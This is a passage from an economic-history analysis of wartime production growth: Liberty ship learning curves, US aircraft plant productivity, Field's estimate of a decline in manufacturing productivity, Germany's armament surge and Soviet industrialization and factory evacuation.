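In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple tested whether yards also lost what they had learned. They replaced cumulative output with a stock of experience that could shrink over time. If a yard lost a tenth of that stock each month, for example, only 28% of it would remain after a year. They reported a high rate of forgetting. Rapping's main result held when they added labour turnover to the analysis. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson went back to the archives and found much less forgetting, possibly none. His more detailed data also let him account for changes in what each yard was building, which can otherwise look like lost knowledge.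 Calship's hours, for instance, fluctuated in mid-1943, when it built 30 tankers on the Liberty hull.

At all four yards, the last Liberty took more hours to build than the best one, and at Oregon it took 80% more. A pure learning curve cannot explain this increase, because it predicts that hours fall as cumulative output rises. The Bureau of Labor Statistics observed that savings from repetition stopped when a yard changed over to another type of ship, and the approaching switch to Victory ships may have had the same effect on the last Liberties.

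### Cranes, unfinished yards and cracked hulls

Rapping had no direct figures for equipment, so he used the number of ways instead. That number hardly changed at any one yard, so workers seemed to produce more and more with the same plant. Thompson's archival data from the Maritime Commission contradict this. Calship's first fourteen ways and their supporting facilities made up only a third of what the Commission eventually authorised for the yard. In January 1942, after Calship had laid 19 keels, the Commission approved $2.8 million for a larger prefabrication plant and more welding equipment. In June, after 50 keels, it approved another $1.9 million, mostly for bigger cranes and more welding equipment.

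Counting ways also misses large differences between yards. Four yards with above-average productivity had 41 tons of crane capacity per way, compared with 27 tons at three less productive yards. They also had about 60% more prefabrication space. Spending on machinery was a less reliable guide to productivity. Bethlehem-Fairfield spent more per way than any of the other yards but had below-average productivity.

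Thompson argues that the war, not learning from earlier ships, determined when Calship got its new cranes. The two approvals of 1942 came on the same days as new contracts for 109 and 60 ships, which followed the attack on Pearl Harbor and heavy losses to submarines. Learning may still have influenced what the yard bought, because managers could see where the work was getting stuck only after they had built some ships. Howard Vickery, vice-chairman of the Maritime Commission, told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted". The new orders can explain why the money arrived in January 1942, but they don't explain why the yard spent it on prefabrication.

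Shipyards gained equipment and experience together, so an analyst can easily mistake the effect of one for that of the other. When Thompson fitted Rapping's equation to the Calship data, he got an exponent of 0.30 on cumulative output, and 0.34 when he used authorised capital instead. A learning rate taken from the Liberty ships to forecast another industry may therefore include the effect of cranes and other equipment, and a firm that doubles its cumulative output without comparable investment should expect a smaller gain.

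Comparing a yard's first ship with its last also makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the difference partly reflects the completion of the yard itself. MarineLink's *Ugly Ducklings & Steaming the Way to Victory in WWII* describes how builders put up many of the yards around ships already under construction. At South Portland in Maine, workers laid the first keel in September 1941. In January 1942 the yard was building four ships with only three of its seven planned cranes in operation, and crews were welding two of those ships largely by hand. Vickery said that a new yard took about a year to "get really producing". At Calship the twentieth ship took 157 days, and the twenty-first, begun two weeks later, took 119. Thompson reads this drop as a sign that the prefabrication plant had come into full use.

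The ships also varied in quality. By early 1946, 103 Liberties had suffered fractures that sank or endangered them, and another 291 had cracks that could have become dangerous. Together these were about 15% of the fleet. The most famous fracture was in a different type of ship, the Portland-built tanker *Schenectady*, which split in two in January 1943 while moored in calm water. A month later another ship cracked across the deck and partway down the sides, and only the rivets in her side seams kept her from breaking in two.

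Haste was one cause of weak welds. Yards paid bonuses for fast work, and some welders saved time by laying loose electrodes and bits of iron in a groove and covering them with a thin weld, which left a weak joint. At Calship, some unskilled welders sent friends or relatives to take their qualifying tests. The American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, had accepted some of the risk in early 1942, when it told yards that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more than full durability.

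Thompson tested the link between building speed and cracking on 306 Calship Liberties, controlling for time in service and keel date. Among ships begun before May 1943, a fall in direct labour from 1.25 million hours per ship to 350,000 raised the estimated chance of a fracture from about zero to almost one in three. Design changes then cut that chance to about one in ten at the same number of hours, so the yards could keep most of their speed. The cracks also cancelled little of the gain in productivity. Thompson counted each serious fracture as two months of lost service and 150,000 hours of repairs, and each lesser one as one month and 50,000 hours. With those assumptions, which leave out the loss of crew members' lives, the expected damage never exceeded 3% of the labour used to build the first ship.

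### How much is left for learning?

Thompson's 1997 draft divides the fall in hours at Calship among several factors. It attributes a 45% reduction over the first twenty ships to the completion of the unfinished yard. From then until the end of the programme, it estimates that new capital cut hours by 70%, while the growth of the workforce raised them by 30%. On average, only about 5% of the fall remained unexplained, and Thompson concluded that this left no room for learning by doing as an explanation.

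Thompson's method does not support so strong a conclusion. He assumed that the whole improvement over the first twenty ships came from completing the yard, though the crews were also new. To correct for errors in his estimates of capital, he predicted capital from cumulative output and the date. This correction works only if experience had no direct effect on hours, which is the question at issue. If experience did save labour, the procedure would attribute much of the saving to capital. His estimates also imply that doubling both a yard's capital and its workers would multiply output by about four. That is hard to believe of equipment and labour alone, so his figure for capital probably includes some of the effect of learning.

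The published version, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001), is milder. It concludes that the measured rate of learning depends on whether the analyst includes the new data on capital, and that part of the measured gain came at the expense of quality. Searle's range of 12% to 24% per doubling is best read as the combined effect of experience, equipment, completed yards and some careless welding. The effect of experience alone was smaller, though not necessarily zero. The Bureau of Labor Statistics credited experience with the same type of ship for the fact that the yards nearly met their schedules in 1944 while employment fell.

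Yards could also learn from each other, which Rapping's equation leaves out because it counts only a yard's own past output. *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others* (Thornton and Thompson, 2001) found that these spillovers contributed significantly to productivity and may have mattered more than each yard's own experience. Any one yard's experience did little for the others, but small effects can add up across many yards. Suppose a yard learns a tenth as much from a ship built elsewhere as from one it builds itself. With sixteen equally busy yards, each would learn one and a half times as much from the other fifteen combined as from its own work. Vickery spread some of this knowledge in person by touring the yards and telling each one what the others were doing better.

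## Did war production make factories more productive?

Better methods can keep raising output after a firm has run out of workers and machines to add. Economists measure their contribution with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a factory doubles its workforce and floor space and builds three times as many aircraft, its TFP rises by half. Labour hours per unit, the usual measure in wartime learning curves, also fall when a firm buys more machines, as they did at the Liberty yards.

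American aircraft plants became more productive, though the size of the gain again depends on whether output is measured by the number of aircraft or by their weight. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024) uses the monthly reports that manufacturers filed with the Army Air Forces. From January 1942 to the peak of production, hours worked and floor space each grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of aircraft built per month grew 3.5-fold, which implies that total factor productivity (TFP) rose by about 40%. Measured by weight, TFP rose by roughly 250%. In logarithms, productivity therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the growth in numbers and more than half of the growth in weight. The true figure probably lies between the two, because numbers understate the gain and weight overstates it, since large aircraft tend to need fewer hours per pound.

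### Did large orders cause the gains?

Officials tried to place orders with plants that could deliver quickly, so plants may have received more orders because they were already efficient, rather than becoming efficient by filling them. Ilzetzki found signs of this in production lines with more accumulated output, which had already been more productive during the previous twelve months, before they had the extra experience. A standard learning curve estimate would wrongly attribute that earlier advantage to experience.

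His solution was an instrument, a variable that changes how many aircraft a plant has to build but has no other effect on its productivity. He sorted aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and transports, and predicted each production line's monthly output from the output of the same type at all other plants. Generals chose the mix of fighters and bombers on military grounds. In August 1943, for example, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of the 376 bombers it sent to Schweinfurt in Germany, beyond the range of fighter escorts. The loss strengthened the case for more long-range fighters and had nothing to do with how well any fighter plant was run.

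The data cover 61 plants and 83 models. Labour is the number of hours that went into the last aircraft delivered each month, including work on parts that other plants assembled. Capital is the floor space in use, adjusted for the number of shifts. The regression has the form

log TFP(t+12) − log TFP(t−1) = β × log orders(t) + controls,

where t is the month and the instrument predicts the orders. The controls include output in the previous six months, a separate constant for each line and another for each month. A line is one model at one plant.

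In the published version, 1% more demand raised TFP by about 0.5% after twelve months. Ilzetzki's estimates ranged from 0.38% to 0.55% when he varied the controls and the weighting. If the same relationship held for a doubling of orders, productivity would rise by about 40%, and the plant would need only 1.4 times its former labour and capital. The data may not support an extrapolation that large.

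The estimated effect depends entirely on the instrument, however. A simple regression of productivity on output gives an effect of 0.015%, which is practically zero. Ilzetzki argues that officials also steered orders towards areas with spare labour, where plants may have been less productive, and that this hid the benefit of large orders. That is plausible, but the raw data alone don't show the effect. His estimate also grew from about a third of a percent in a 2023 draft to half a percent in the published article.

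### Why plants short of capacity gained most

Ilzetzki measured how heavily each plant used its capital by comparing actual hours with what the plant would have worked if it had kept its Monday-morning crew going around the clock. The median plant reached 52% at the end of 1942, against about 35% in normal times. Plants that started below the median raised TFP by 0.27% for each extra 1% of demand, and plants above it by 0.50%. (The average effect comes from a separate regression, so it need not fall midway between them.)

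The explanation is that extra output costs more when a plant is already running near capacity. Suppose a new method raises output per hour by 25%, and workers earn time and a half beyond 40 hours a week. A plant that needs 40 hours a week without the method needs 32 with it, and saves eight hours' pay. A plant that needs 60 hours without it needs 48 with it, and saves twelve hours of overtime, worth eighteen hours' normal pay. The second plant produces 50% more than the first, but the method saves it more than twice as much. If introducing the method costs the equivalent of twelve hours' normal pay a week, only the busier plant will adopt it.

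Ilzetzki and his assistants searched newspapers and company reports for the date on which each plant introduced mass-production techniques. Nearly half of the plants had done so by the end of the war, and almost all of those had started with high utilisation. Only high-utilisation plants passed more work to outside workshops when orders rose. The share of hours worked in these workshops rose from 10% to 30% at the median plant.

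Managers also had to limit absences. The median plant lost 5% of its hours to absence at the start of 1943 and 9% that December. Companies sent nurses to visit absent workers, opened nurseries and held prize draws for perfect attendance. By 1945 the absence rate was back to 5%. After a surge in orders, absence rose less at plants with long working weeks than at plants with shorter ones. Ilzetzki takes this as a sign that managers under pressure dealt with the problem.

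Chodorow-Reich (2021), commenting on an early draft in *Discussion*, questions whether all of this is productivity. Managers who rearrange an assembly line so that a second crew can work beside the first have arguably improved their methods, but they have also used the building more intensively. If a bonus makes workers hammer doors on faster, output per hour rises through effort. Ilzetzki's adjustment for shifts accounts for longer operating hours but not for a faster pace of work. The distinction between effort and better methods matters for a production ramp because people can only work so fast. Longer hours, at least, cannot explain the gains of 1943, since utilisation and the average working week both fell that year while productivity surged.

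Plants might also have saved hours by leaving more work to the modification centres, but Ilzetzki found almost no relationship between productivity growth at a plant and employment growth at the centre that altered its aircraft.

### Experience or the passage of time?

Lafond and colleagues covered a much wider range of goods, from aircraft and ships to ammunition and medical supplies. They assumed that the unit cost c depends on cumulative output Z and on time t:

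c = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at).

The constant b measures the effect of experience with the product, and a measures improvement that would have come without it. In peacetime, low costs attract buyers, so manufacturers gain experience faster with cheap products. Military buyers cared much less about price. In 1940 price was among the official criteria for placing contracts, but a revised list of March 1942 left it out and put speed of delivery first.

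| Data | Series | Measure of cost | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, ships and Ford vehicles | 152 | Labour hours per unit | 14% | 33% |
| Munitions of all kinds | 523 | Unit cost at two dates | 4% | 60% |
| Branches of the Army | 7 | Contract prices | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. For forecasting a production ramp, the size of the saving per doubling of experience matters just as much. Wright's 20% was for labour in aircraft assembly, where savings were unusually large. Across munitions in general, each doubling cut the full cost by only about 4% once the time trend is taken out.

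The even split is approximate. The contract-price result is fragile, because the effect of experience vanishes when the analysis allows each branch its own time trend. The price analysis also excludes the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other ordinary goods, and whose prices rose. The time trend may also partly reflect the war, because it includes any improvement that all products shared, such as better machine tools or methods copied from other industries, and war orders may have sped up those improvements.

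Lafond and colleagues disagree with Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* about what drives the gains within a plant. Lafond and colleagues found that the current rate of output made almost no difference once they allowed for experience and time. For example, monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but labour per car kept falling. Ilzetzki found nearly the reverse: the effect of experience faded quickly once he controlled for current output. He warns that his instrument may simply predict current demand better than cumulative demand.

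Mishina's study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle supports the view that pressure matters more than repetition. Boeing largely fixed the design after 134 of the 6,981 aircraft the plant built, so the B-17 should have been ideal for learning by repetition. But productivity stopped improving when the plant cut its rate of production, even though cumulative output kept rising. After allowing for capital, Mishina rejected cumulative output as the cause of the savings. Lafond and colleagues reply that this pattern doesn't hold across their data. One plant isn't conclusive evidence, but its record is a reason not to assume that costs will keep falling once the rate of production stops rising.

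### How plants can learn while manufacturing gets worse

Manufacturing as a whole seems to have become less productive. TFP in American manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, according to Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. It had grown by about 3% a year between 1929 and 1941. His method is growth accounting:

TFP growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth.

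Capital includes the plants that the government owned, which by 1944 added 50% to the private stock.

Plants can become more productive with experience while the sector's productivity falls, because each change of product lowers their productivity at first. Suppose a group of workers each make refrigerators worth $2 an hour at constant prices. They switch to aircraft parts, start at 80 cents an hour and reach $1.60 two years later. Their productivity has doubled but is still 20% lower than before the switch. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, gives a peacetime parallel. When Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927, its output fell from about 1.55 million cars to 400,000 in a year.

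During the war, many firms changed products at the same time, and some did so several times. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) relays Field's account that productivity gains from learning in 1942–43 were too small to make up for the previous year's drop, and that further product changes brought a new decline in 1944.

Shortages reduced productivity further. Japan's conquests cut off most natural rubber, and firms often had to stop work for lack of materials, parts or, by mid-1943, labour, as Coolidge Review's *The Great Depression’s Hidden Economic Miracle* describes. Managers responded by hoarding. For example, a manager who fears running out of bearings orders more than the plant needs, and the surplus sits unused while another plant is idle for lack of bearings.

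Many historians also blame inexperienced workers for weak wartime productivity. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, is less convinced. He argues that employers valued women's dexterity in small assembly work, and that experienced men lost much of their advantage when the product changed. High turnover may have hurt productivity more. The quit rate at the median aircraft plant peaked at nearly 6% a month, which, if sustained for a year, would mean replacing more than two thirds of the workforce.

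### How solid is Field's decline?

The weakest part of Field's wartime estimate is how he adjusts for munitions prices. He uses price indices for consumer goods to convert the value of manufacturing output into quantities, though about 40% of output in 1944 was munitions. The decline in productivity he estimates adds up to about 11% over three years. If the true quantity of munitions was 30% higher than his method implies, that decline would disappear. An error of that size is possible, because the average cost of a B-17 fell by about a third during the war while consumer prices rose.

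Field answers that falling costs for each model can hide inflation from one model to the next. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24, and no market test could establish how much of the difference reflected a better aircraft. Wartime statisticians assumed munitions prices were flat. The Federal Reserve's industrial production index is no better as a check, because by 1944 more than half of it was estimated from hours worked, adjusted upward for assumed productivity gains.

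Field puts more trust in his comparison of 1941 with 1948, both years of mostly civilian production. TFP fell by 1.4% a year between them. This is good evidence that the war left manufacturing with little lasting gain, but it can't show how productive the factories were in 1944. Field also cites work by Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro that supports the direction of his wartime result. They found that the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan-era military build-ups reduced manufacturing productivity in their first years.

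Published responses have mostly been favourable. Rockoff accepts the decline but suggests that success in the war made engineers more confident and companies more willing to fund them. Robert Gordon, who had argued that the war was perhaps the main contributor to the century's leap in productivity, remains unconvinced. Field (2018) set out to rebut Gordon's view in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*.

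Field's result is compatible with Ilzetzki's because Ilzetzki's method leaves out most of the losses that Field counts. Ilzetzki compared each line with itself while the line built one model, and he treated a major design change as the start of a new model. His monthly constants also removed the effect of any shortage that hit all plants equally. A forecaster who applies a single product's learning rate to a whole industry would leave out the same losses, and the error grows each time the industry changes its product.

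### Germany's armament miracle

David Mitch, in *Comments on Alexander Field*, suggests comparing the American experience with mobilisation elsewhere. The most famous production surge attributed to management is Germany's. Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942. The standard index of German weapons output barely changed between 1940 and 1941, but by 1944 it was about 2.8 times its 1941 level, a doubling time of two years. Speer attributed the increase to his own reorganisation, which gave industrialists more control, concentrated production and reduced the number of models, and many historians believed him.

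The economic historians Jonas Scherner and Jochen Streb tested this account by using audit reports to track productivity in individual armaments firms before and after Speer's appointment. They found no sudden break that his reforms would explain. They attribute much of the growth to learning, a growing stock of plant and machinery, and earlier reforms, including fixed-price contracts that let firms keep what they saved. Speer's ministry also exploited millions of forced labourers, which raised output by adding workers and caused terrible suffering.

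The audits cannshow what would have happened without Speer. Some of the learning after 1942 may be due to him, because cutting the number of models gives each plant longer production runs. Fixed-price contracts also don't fully explain the gains, since labour per aircraft fell steeply in the United States under contracts that reimbursed firms' costs. Even so, the surge is poor evidence that a brilliant manager, human or AI, can quickly double output from the same resources.

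American aircraft plants give a rough upper limit on what better management added in a favourable case. Their TFP rose 40% in about two years, a pace that would double output in about four years with no extra labour or capital. The weight figure would give a doubling time of just over a year, but part of that gain came from building larger aircraft. Both figures also include the effects of experience and specialised tools. The aircraft makers also had an unusual opportunity to adopt mass-production principles that carmakers had already worked out. A factory that already uses the best known methods does not have that opportunity.

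## How did the Soviet Union build heavy industry and then move it east?

American war production drew on existing steelworks, car plants and machine tool makers, whereas the Soviet Union had created much of its heavy industry in the twelve years before the war. It lost a large part of that industry to the German invasion in 1941, yet in 1942 it built four times as many tanks as Germany.

### The Five-Year Plans

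In 1928 Joseph Stalin's government began its first Five-Year Plan, which set output targets for each major industry and directed investment, materials and workers towards meeting them. Official figures put steel output at 4.3 million tonnes that year and 18.3 million in 1940. The growth multiples below come from *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012), a set of economics lecture slides.

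| | Growth, 1928–40 | Average annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | 20-fold | 1.28 | 2.8 years |
| Electricity | 9-fold | 1.20 | 3.8 years |
| Pig iron | 4.5-fold | 1.13 | 5.5 years |
| Steel | 4.3-fold | 1.13 | 5.7 years |
| GDP per person | 1.8-fold | 1.05 | 14 years |

Official figures imply somewhat larger increases in electricity, from 5 billion to about 48 billion kilowatt-hours, and in machine tools, from about 2,000 to 58,000 a year.

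These rates are far below that of American aircraft production, which doubled by weight every ten months between 1939 and 1944. But Soviet heavy industry kept growing for twelve years, mostly by adding new capacity, because the country had few plants to convert. Machine tools are the product most relevant to an industrial explosion, since factories use them to make more machines. Even their output took two to three years to double, from a very small base and with a lot of imported equipment.

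Growth of the whole economy is much less certain. In official statistics, national income rose by about 14% a year between 1928 and 1940, which would double it in just over five years. Western estimates are closer to 6%, or a doubling in twelve years, and the Russian economist Grigorii Khanin estimated about 3%.

Part of the gap comes from hidden inflation, according to *The Soviet Union* (Harrison, 1998), one of several studies in which the economic historian Mark Harrison reconstructed the Soviet accounts. Superiors judged managers by the value of their output. If a manager altered a machine slightly and charged much more for it, the price increase appeared in the statistics as extra production.

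The rest of the gap would exist even with honest reporting. Soviet statisticians valued output at the prices of 1926–27, when machinery was scarce and expensive. Suppose a hypothetical economy makes 10 machines and 900 sacks of grain, and later makes 200 machines and the same amount of grain. At the earlier price of ten sacks per machine, output has risen by 190%. If mass production has since cut the price to two sacks, using that price for both years gives a rise of only 41%.

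Physical counts avoid both problems, although officials could still misreport them. The economist Evsey Domar compared relying on them to ordering a banana, which is safer than hash when you don't trust a restaurant's cook. The table's figures for steel and electricity are therefore more reliable than any estimate of Soviet GDP.

### Where the resources came from

The government paid for the new plants by holding down consumption. The economist Abram Bergson estimated that investment rose from about an eighth of national output in 1928 to about a quarter in 1937. In the mid-1930s, 85% of industrial investment went into making more producer goods, such as steel and machinery, according to *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (Harrison, 2000). Between 1928 and 1940 the stock of buildings and equipment in metallurgy and machine-building grew more than eightfold, but barely grew in farming,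 housing and consumer goods.

Workers came from the villages, and farming's share of the labour force fell from 74% to 54% in twelve years. But industry gained workers and machines much faster than it improved at using them. Value added per hour worked fell by a quarter between 1928 and 1932, and in 1940 it was still 3% below the 1928 level. Industrial output had therefore grown no faster than hours worked, despite the new equipment.

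The government needed grain to feed factory workers and, as one of its main exports, to pay for foreign machinery. Peasants had little reason to sell it while there were few goods to buy with the money. From early 1930 the government forced them into collective farms, where officials could take the state's share of the harvest first and leave the peasants the rest. Harrison (2009) explains in *Industry and the Economy* that this at first brought in millions of tons more grain than the market would have supplied. But too little remained to feed the livestock, so peasants slaughtered them, and the loss of horses damaged later harvests. Bad weather reduced harvests further, and the state kept taking grain.

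The historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft estimate that the famine of 1931–33 killed between 5.5 and 6.5 million people, and some other estimates are higher. Ukraine lost the most people, and Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population. The government also sent millions into internal exile or labour camps, and killed about a million people in the political terror of 1937–38. Harrison concludes that rapid industrialization took place despite collectivization, which was so destructive that it soon reduced what the state could take from the countryside. China's Great Leap Forward later combined forced industrial growth with grain seizures and caused an even deadlier famine.

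Imported designs saved the new industries years of development. Albert Kahn's Detroit firm, which had designed Ford's largest car plants, drew up plans in 1929 for a tractor factory at Stalingrad. American companies made its steel frame and shipped it across the Atlantic in pieces. The factory opened in June 1930, about a year after the contract, but took almost two more years to reach its planned rate of output. Kahn's engineers also set up a design office in Moscow, where they trained Soviet draughtsmen and worked on more than 500 plants before their contract ended in 1932.

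Magnitogorsk, the most famous project of the first plan, followed a similar pattern. The government built this steelworks and its city beside a mountain of iron ore in the southern Urals. An American firm, Arthur McKee of Cleveland, provided the early designs, modelled on the United States Steel works at Gary, Indiana. Construction began in 1929, and the first blast furnace produced iron early in 1932. Deported peasants made up a large part of the workforce, and many lived in tents and barracks through the winter. The site had no suitable coal, so trains brought it from the Kuznetsk basin, about 2,000 kilometres away.

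### Would another path have been as fast?

In *Farm to Factory* (2003), the economic historian Robert Allen argues that the plans made the Soviet Union grow faster than a market economy would have. He reasons that the countryside had far more workers than it needed, so moving them into industry reduced farm output only slightly. Private firms hire only as many people as they can employ at a profit, but Soviet managers had targets to meet and expected the state to cover their losses, so they hired more. Investing in steel and machinery also let the country make the equipment for its next round of investment. Collectivization added little to output in Allen's simulations, where an economy with the same investment policy but private peasant farms produced nearly as much by the end of the 1930s.

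Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013) reach a much more negative verdict in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*. They use a growth model with a farm sector and an industrial sector to measure the barriers that kept labour and capital from moving to where they would have produced more. They then compare the Soviet record with what the model predicts if the barriers of tsarist Russia had persisted. They find that Stalin's policies left the population worse off by the equivalent of 24% of its consumption between 1928 and 1940, and better off by 16% after 1941. Someone born in 1928 ended up about 1% worse off over a lifetime, not counting the harm from repression.

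In a column reposted in Anti-Dismal's *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development* (2014), Cheremukhin and colleagues answer their title question with "a definite 'no'". Allen's conclusion is less directly opposed to theirs than it seems, because much of his case concerns output and theirs concerns welfare. A steelworks adds to output as soon as it runs, but adds little to consumption until much later. The conclusions also depend heavily on the choice of comparison. Allen expects that a capitalist Russia would have resembled the many poor countries that grew slowly between the wars, whereas Cheremukhin and colleagues also compare Russia with Japan, which grew quickly. Nobody can observe how Russia would have developed without a revolution, so this part of the dispute may never be settled.

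*Was Stalin necessary for Russian industrialization* (Blattman 2013) quotes defenders of Stalin's policies, who argue that the Soviet Union would have lost to Germany without heavy industry, and that a calculation based on consumption leaves this out. Harrison agrees that the Russian economy of 1914 could not have withstood the invasion of 1941. But an economy on another path would also have grown in the 27 years between. The defenders' argument establishes that the country needed a large arms industry by 1941, but not that it needed collectivization to build one.

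### Evacuating the factories

Much of the new industry stood in Ukraine and western Russia, in the path of the German army. The government had made no plans for moving it, because its war plans assumed that the Red Army would hold the frontier. On the second day of the invasion, Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals. On the third day, he ordered the evacuation of the country's main rolling mill for tank armour, at Mariupol on the southern coast, and set up a committee to organise evacuation from the whole war zone.

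By the end of 1941 more than 1,500 enterprises had begun to move. Nearly half of the evacuated factories went to the Urals, and most of the rest went to the Volga region, western Siberia, Kazakhstan and central Asia. Workers dismantled the machines and loaded them onto trains, filling about a million railway wagons. Harrison estimates that they moved up to an eighth of Soviet industrial assets. Managers had to judge when to leave, because going too early meant losing production and waiting too long meant losing everything. The trains also competed for track with troops and ammunition, and sometimes arrived at places that had no buildings, power or housing ready.

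Factory No. 183 in Kharkov, a former locomotive works, was the first to build the T-34, the main Soviet tank of the war. Its workers began dismantling it in September 1941, and the last train left on 19 October, five days before German troops took the city. The machines went to Nizhny Tagil in the Urals, where a modern railway wagon works already had large halls, power and rail connections. By the end of December, workers there had assembled 25 tanks, largely from parts they had brought with them. Harrison mentions a Kharkov plant, probably this one, that delivered tanks again seven weeks after its evacuation. No. 183 built about 1,600 T-34s in 1941 and about 5,700 in 1942.

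This was one of the fastest recoveries. Some factories evacuated in 1941 still stood idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers. Industry-wide figures are a better guide to the typical delay. According to *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II* (Harrison, 1994), the share of aircraft factory capacity east of the Urals rose from 7% in 1940 to 77% in 1942. Aircraft output fell from 2,200 a month in the third quarter of 1941 to 1,059 in the fourth, and did not pass its earlier level until the third quarter of 1942. The move therefore set the industry back by about a year.

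A state could finish a single job much faster by putting everything into it. In the autumn of 1941, a tank plant in Chelyabinsk needed a heavy press to stamp turret parts. Vasilii Emelyanov, the official in charge, knew that setting one up normally took four to six months. The crew put beds and food next to the site, worked without the usual breaks and had the press running within two weeks. This account comes from Emelyanov himself, in a Soviet collection of memoirs, so he may have exaggerated. Like the Liberty ship that one yard built in seven days, a single urgent job is weak evidence of how fast the same people could have done fifty.

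### Tanks from a shrinking economy

Output of tanks and aircraft grew as follows. The tank figures include self-propelled guns.

| Year | Tanks | Annual multiplier | Combat aircraft | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2,800 | – | 8,300 | – |
| 1941 | 6,600 | 2.4 | 12,400 | 1.5 |
| 1942 | 24,700 | 3.7 | 21,700 | 1.8 |
| 1943 | 24,000 | 0.97 | 29,900 | 1.4 |
| 1944 | 29,000 | 1.2 | 33,200 | 1.1 |

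Soviet tank production doubled about every six months between 1941 and 1942. In 1942 the Soviet Union built almost exactly as many tanks as the much richer United States. Tank counts understate the growth during that year, because light tanks fell from more than half of output at the start to less than a quarter at the end. Total war production came within 5% of its peak in the last quarter of 1942, eighteen months before Germany's began to level off.

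The entire Soviet defence industry produced 3.7 times as much in 1942 as in 1940, measured at fixed prices. Harrison's figures allow a rough breakdown of that growth. Employment in the industry rose by half, while in Soviet engineering as a whole, hours per worker rose by about 36% and value added per hour by 82%. Together, these increases would multiply output by about 3.7, with higher value added per hour contributing more than either extra workers or longer hours.

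Some of this gain was a recovery, because output per hour across Soviet industry had fallen by an eighth between 1939 and 1940. Harrison attributes much of the rest to mass production. During the 1930s the government had forced arms factories to adopt standard, interchangeable parts, despite resistance from craft-trained engineers. The army also accepted fewer models and fewer improvements in return for longer production runs. At the start of 1944 Germany was making 42 types of aircraft and the Soviet Union 18. One Soviet factory built more than 15,000 Il-2 ground-attack aircraft.

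Building a T-34 took about 8,000 hours of labour in 1941 and 3,700 in 1943, according to a table from Harrison's *Accounting for War* reproduced in the forum thread *Looking for man hour cost of helicopters, planes, ships and other stuff*. Soviet factories built about 3,000 T-34s in 1941, 12,500 in 1942 and 15,700 in 1943, so cumulative output doubled nearly four times between the middle of 1941 and the middle of 1943. These figures imply that labour per tank fell by about 18% with each doubling, close to the 20% Theodore Wright found for American aircraft. As at the Liberty yards, the saving reflects other changes as well as experience, since engineers simplified the tank and introduced automatic welding.

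The cost of a T-34 at No. 183 fell even during the move. Tank Archives' *T-34 Prices* (2018) gives 433,000 rubles per tank in 1940, 252,000 in 1941, 162,000 in 1942 and 137,000 in 1943. Tanks from newer producers cost much more. A T-34 from Factory No. 174 cost 313,000 rubles in 1942, almost twice as much as one from No. 183.

The differences in labour were just as large. In January 1942 Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister for tank production, complained that one factory took 2,700 hours to build a diesel tank engine that another built in 600. In his order, translated in Tank Archives' *Man Hours* (2019), he accused managers of meeting their targets by asking for more tools and workers instead of improving their methods. He told his technical department to pass on the leading factories' methods to the rest. With gaps this wide, a ministry could greatly raise output by spreading methods that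 some of its factories already used.

### How close was the economy to collapse?

While weapons production multiplied, almost everything else shrank. Official figures show steel output falling from 18 million tonnes in 1940 to 8 million in 1942, coal from 166 million to 76 million, and the grain harvest from 96 million to under 30 million. The invasion caused much of this by taking mines, steelworks and farmland. Mobilization made it worse by drawing men, horses, fuel and transport away from what remained. In Harrison's reconstruction, real output changed as follows:

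| Billion rubles, 1937 prices | 1940 | 1942 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence industry | 10.5 | 38.7 | +269% |
| Civilian industry | 64.5 | 26.1 | −60% |
| Agriculture | 69.9 | 27.4 | −61% |
| Whole economy | 253.9 | 166.8 | −34% |

Arms factories kept growing because they took a much larger share of a smaller supply. Defence industry used 13% of rolled steel in 1940 and 49% in 1942, and its share of fuel and power rose from 19% to 75%. Military production also drew resources from civilian industry in the United States, but to a lesser extent. The Soviet tank multiplier of 3.7 is therefore very poor evidence of how fast an economy could expand all its industry at once.

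The diversion could not have continued for long. In 1942 new investment did not cover the wear on existing buildings and machines, and there was not enough food or fuel to keep everyone alive. Harrison estimates that about 9,000 soldiers died on an average day that year, along with at least 2,000 civilians who would have lived in peacetime. A fifth of labour camp prisoners died within the year. Arms factories were also at risk because they needed food for their workers, and metal and power from industries that were shrinking.

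Harrison's *The USSR and Total War* (2005) asks why the economy nevertheless held together. In his model, each citizen chooses between serving the war effort and looking after himself, for instance by stealing food or deserting his job. A few thieves do not threaten the system, because the police can catch them and most people still expect to gain from victory. As their number grows, however, production falls, defeat becomes more likely and people have less to gain by staying loyal. Past a certain point, each defection encourages more, and the war effort collapses. A poor economy under invasion can come close to that point even while its weapons output is rising.

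Stalin's harsh punishments made disloyalty more dangerous, and German brutality made surrender less attractive. Harrison argues that both kept the country from collapsing, and that foreign aid helped by leaving more for everyone. The model can't measure how close the Soviet Union was to the tipping point. But the falling population and capital stock are strong evidence that it could not have sustained its 1942 effort on its own resources for many more months.

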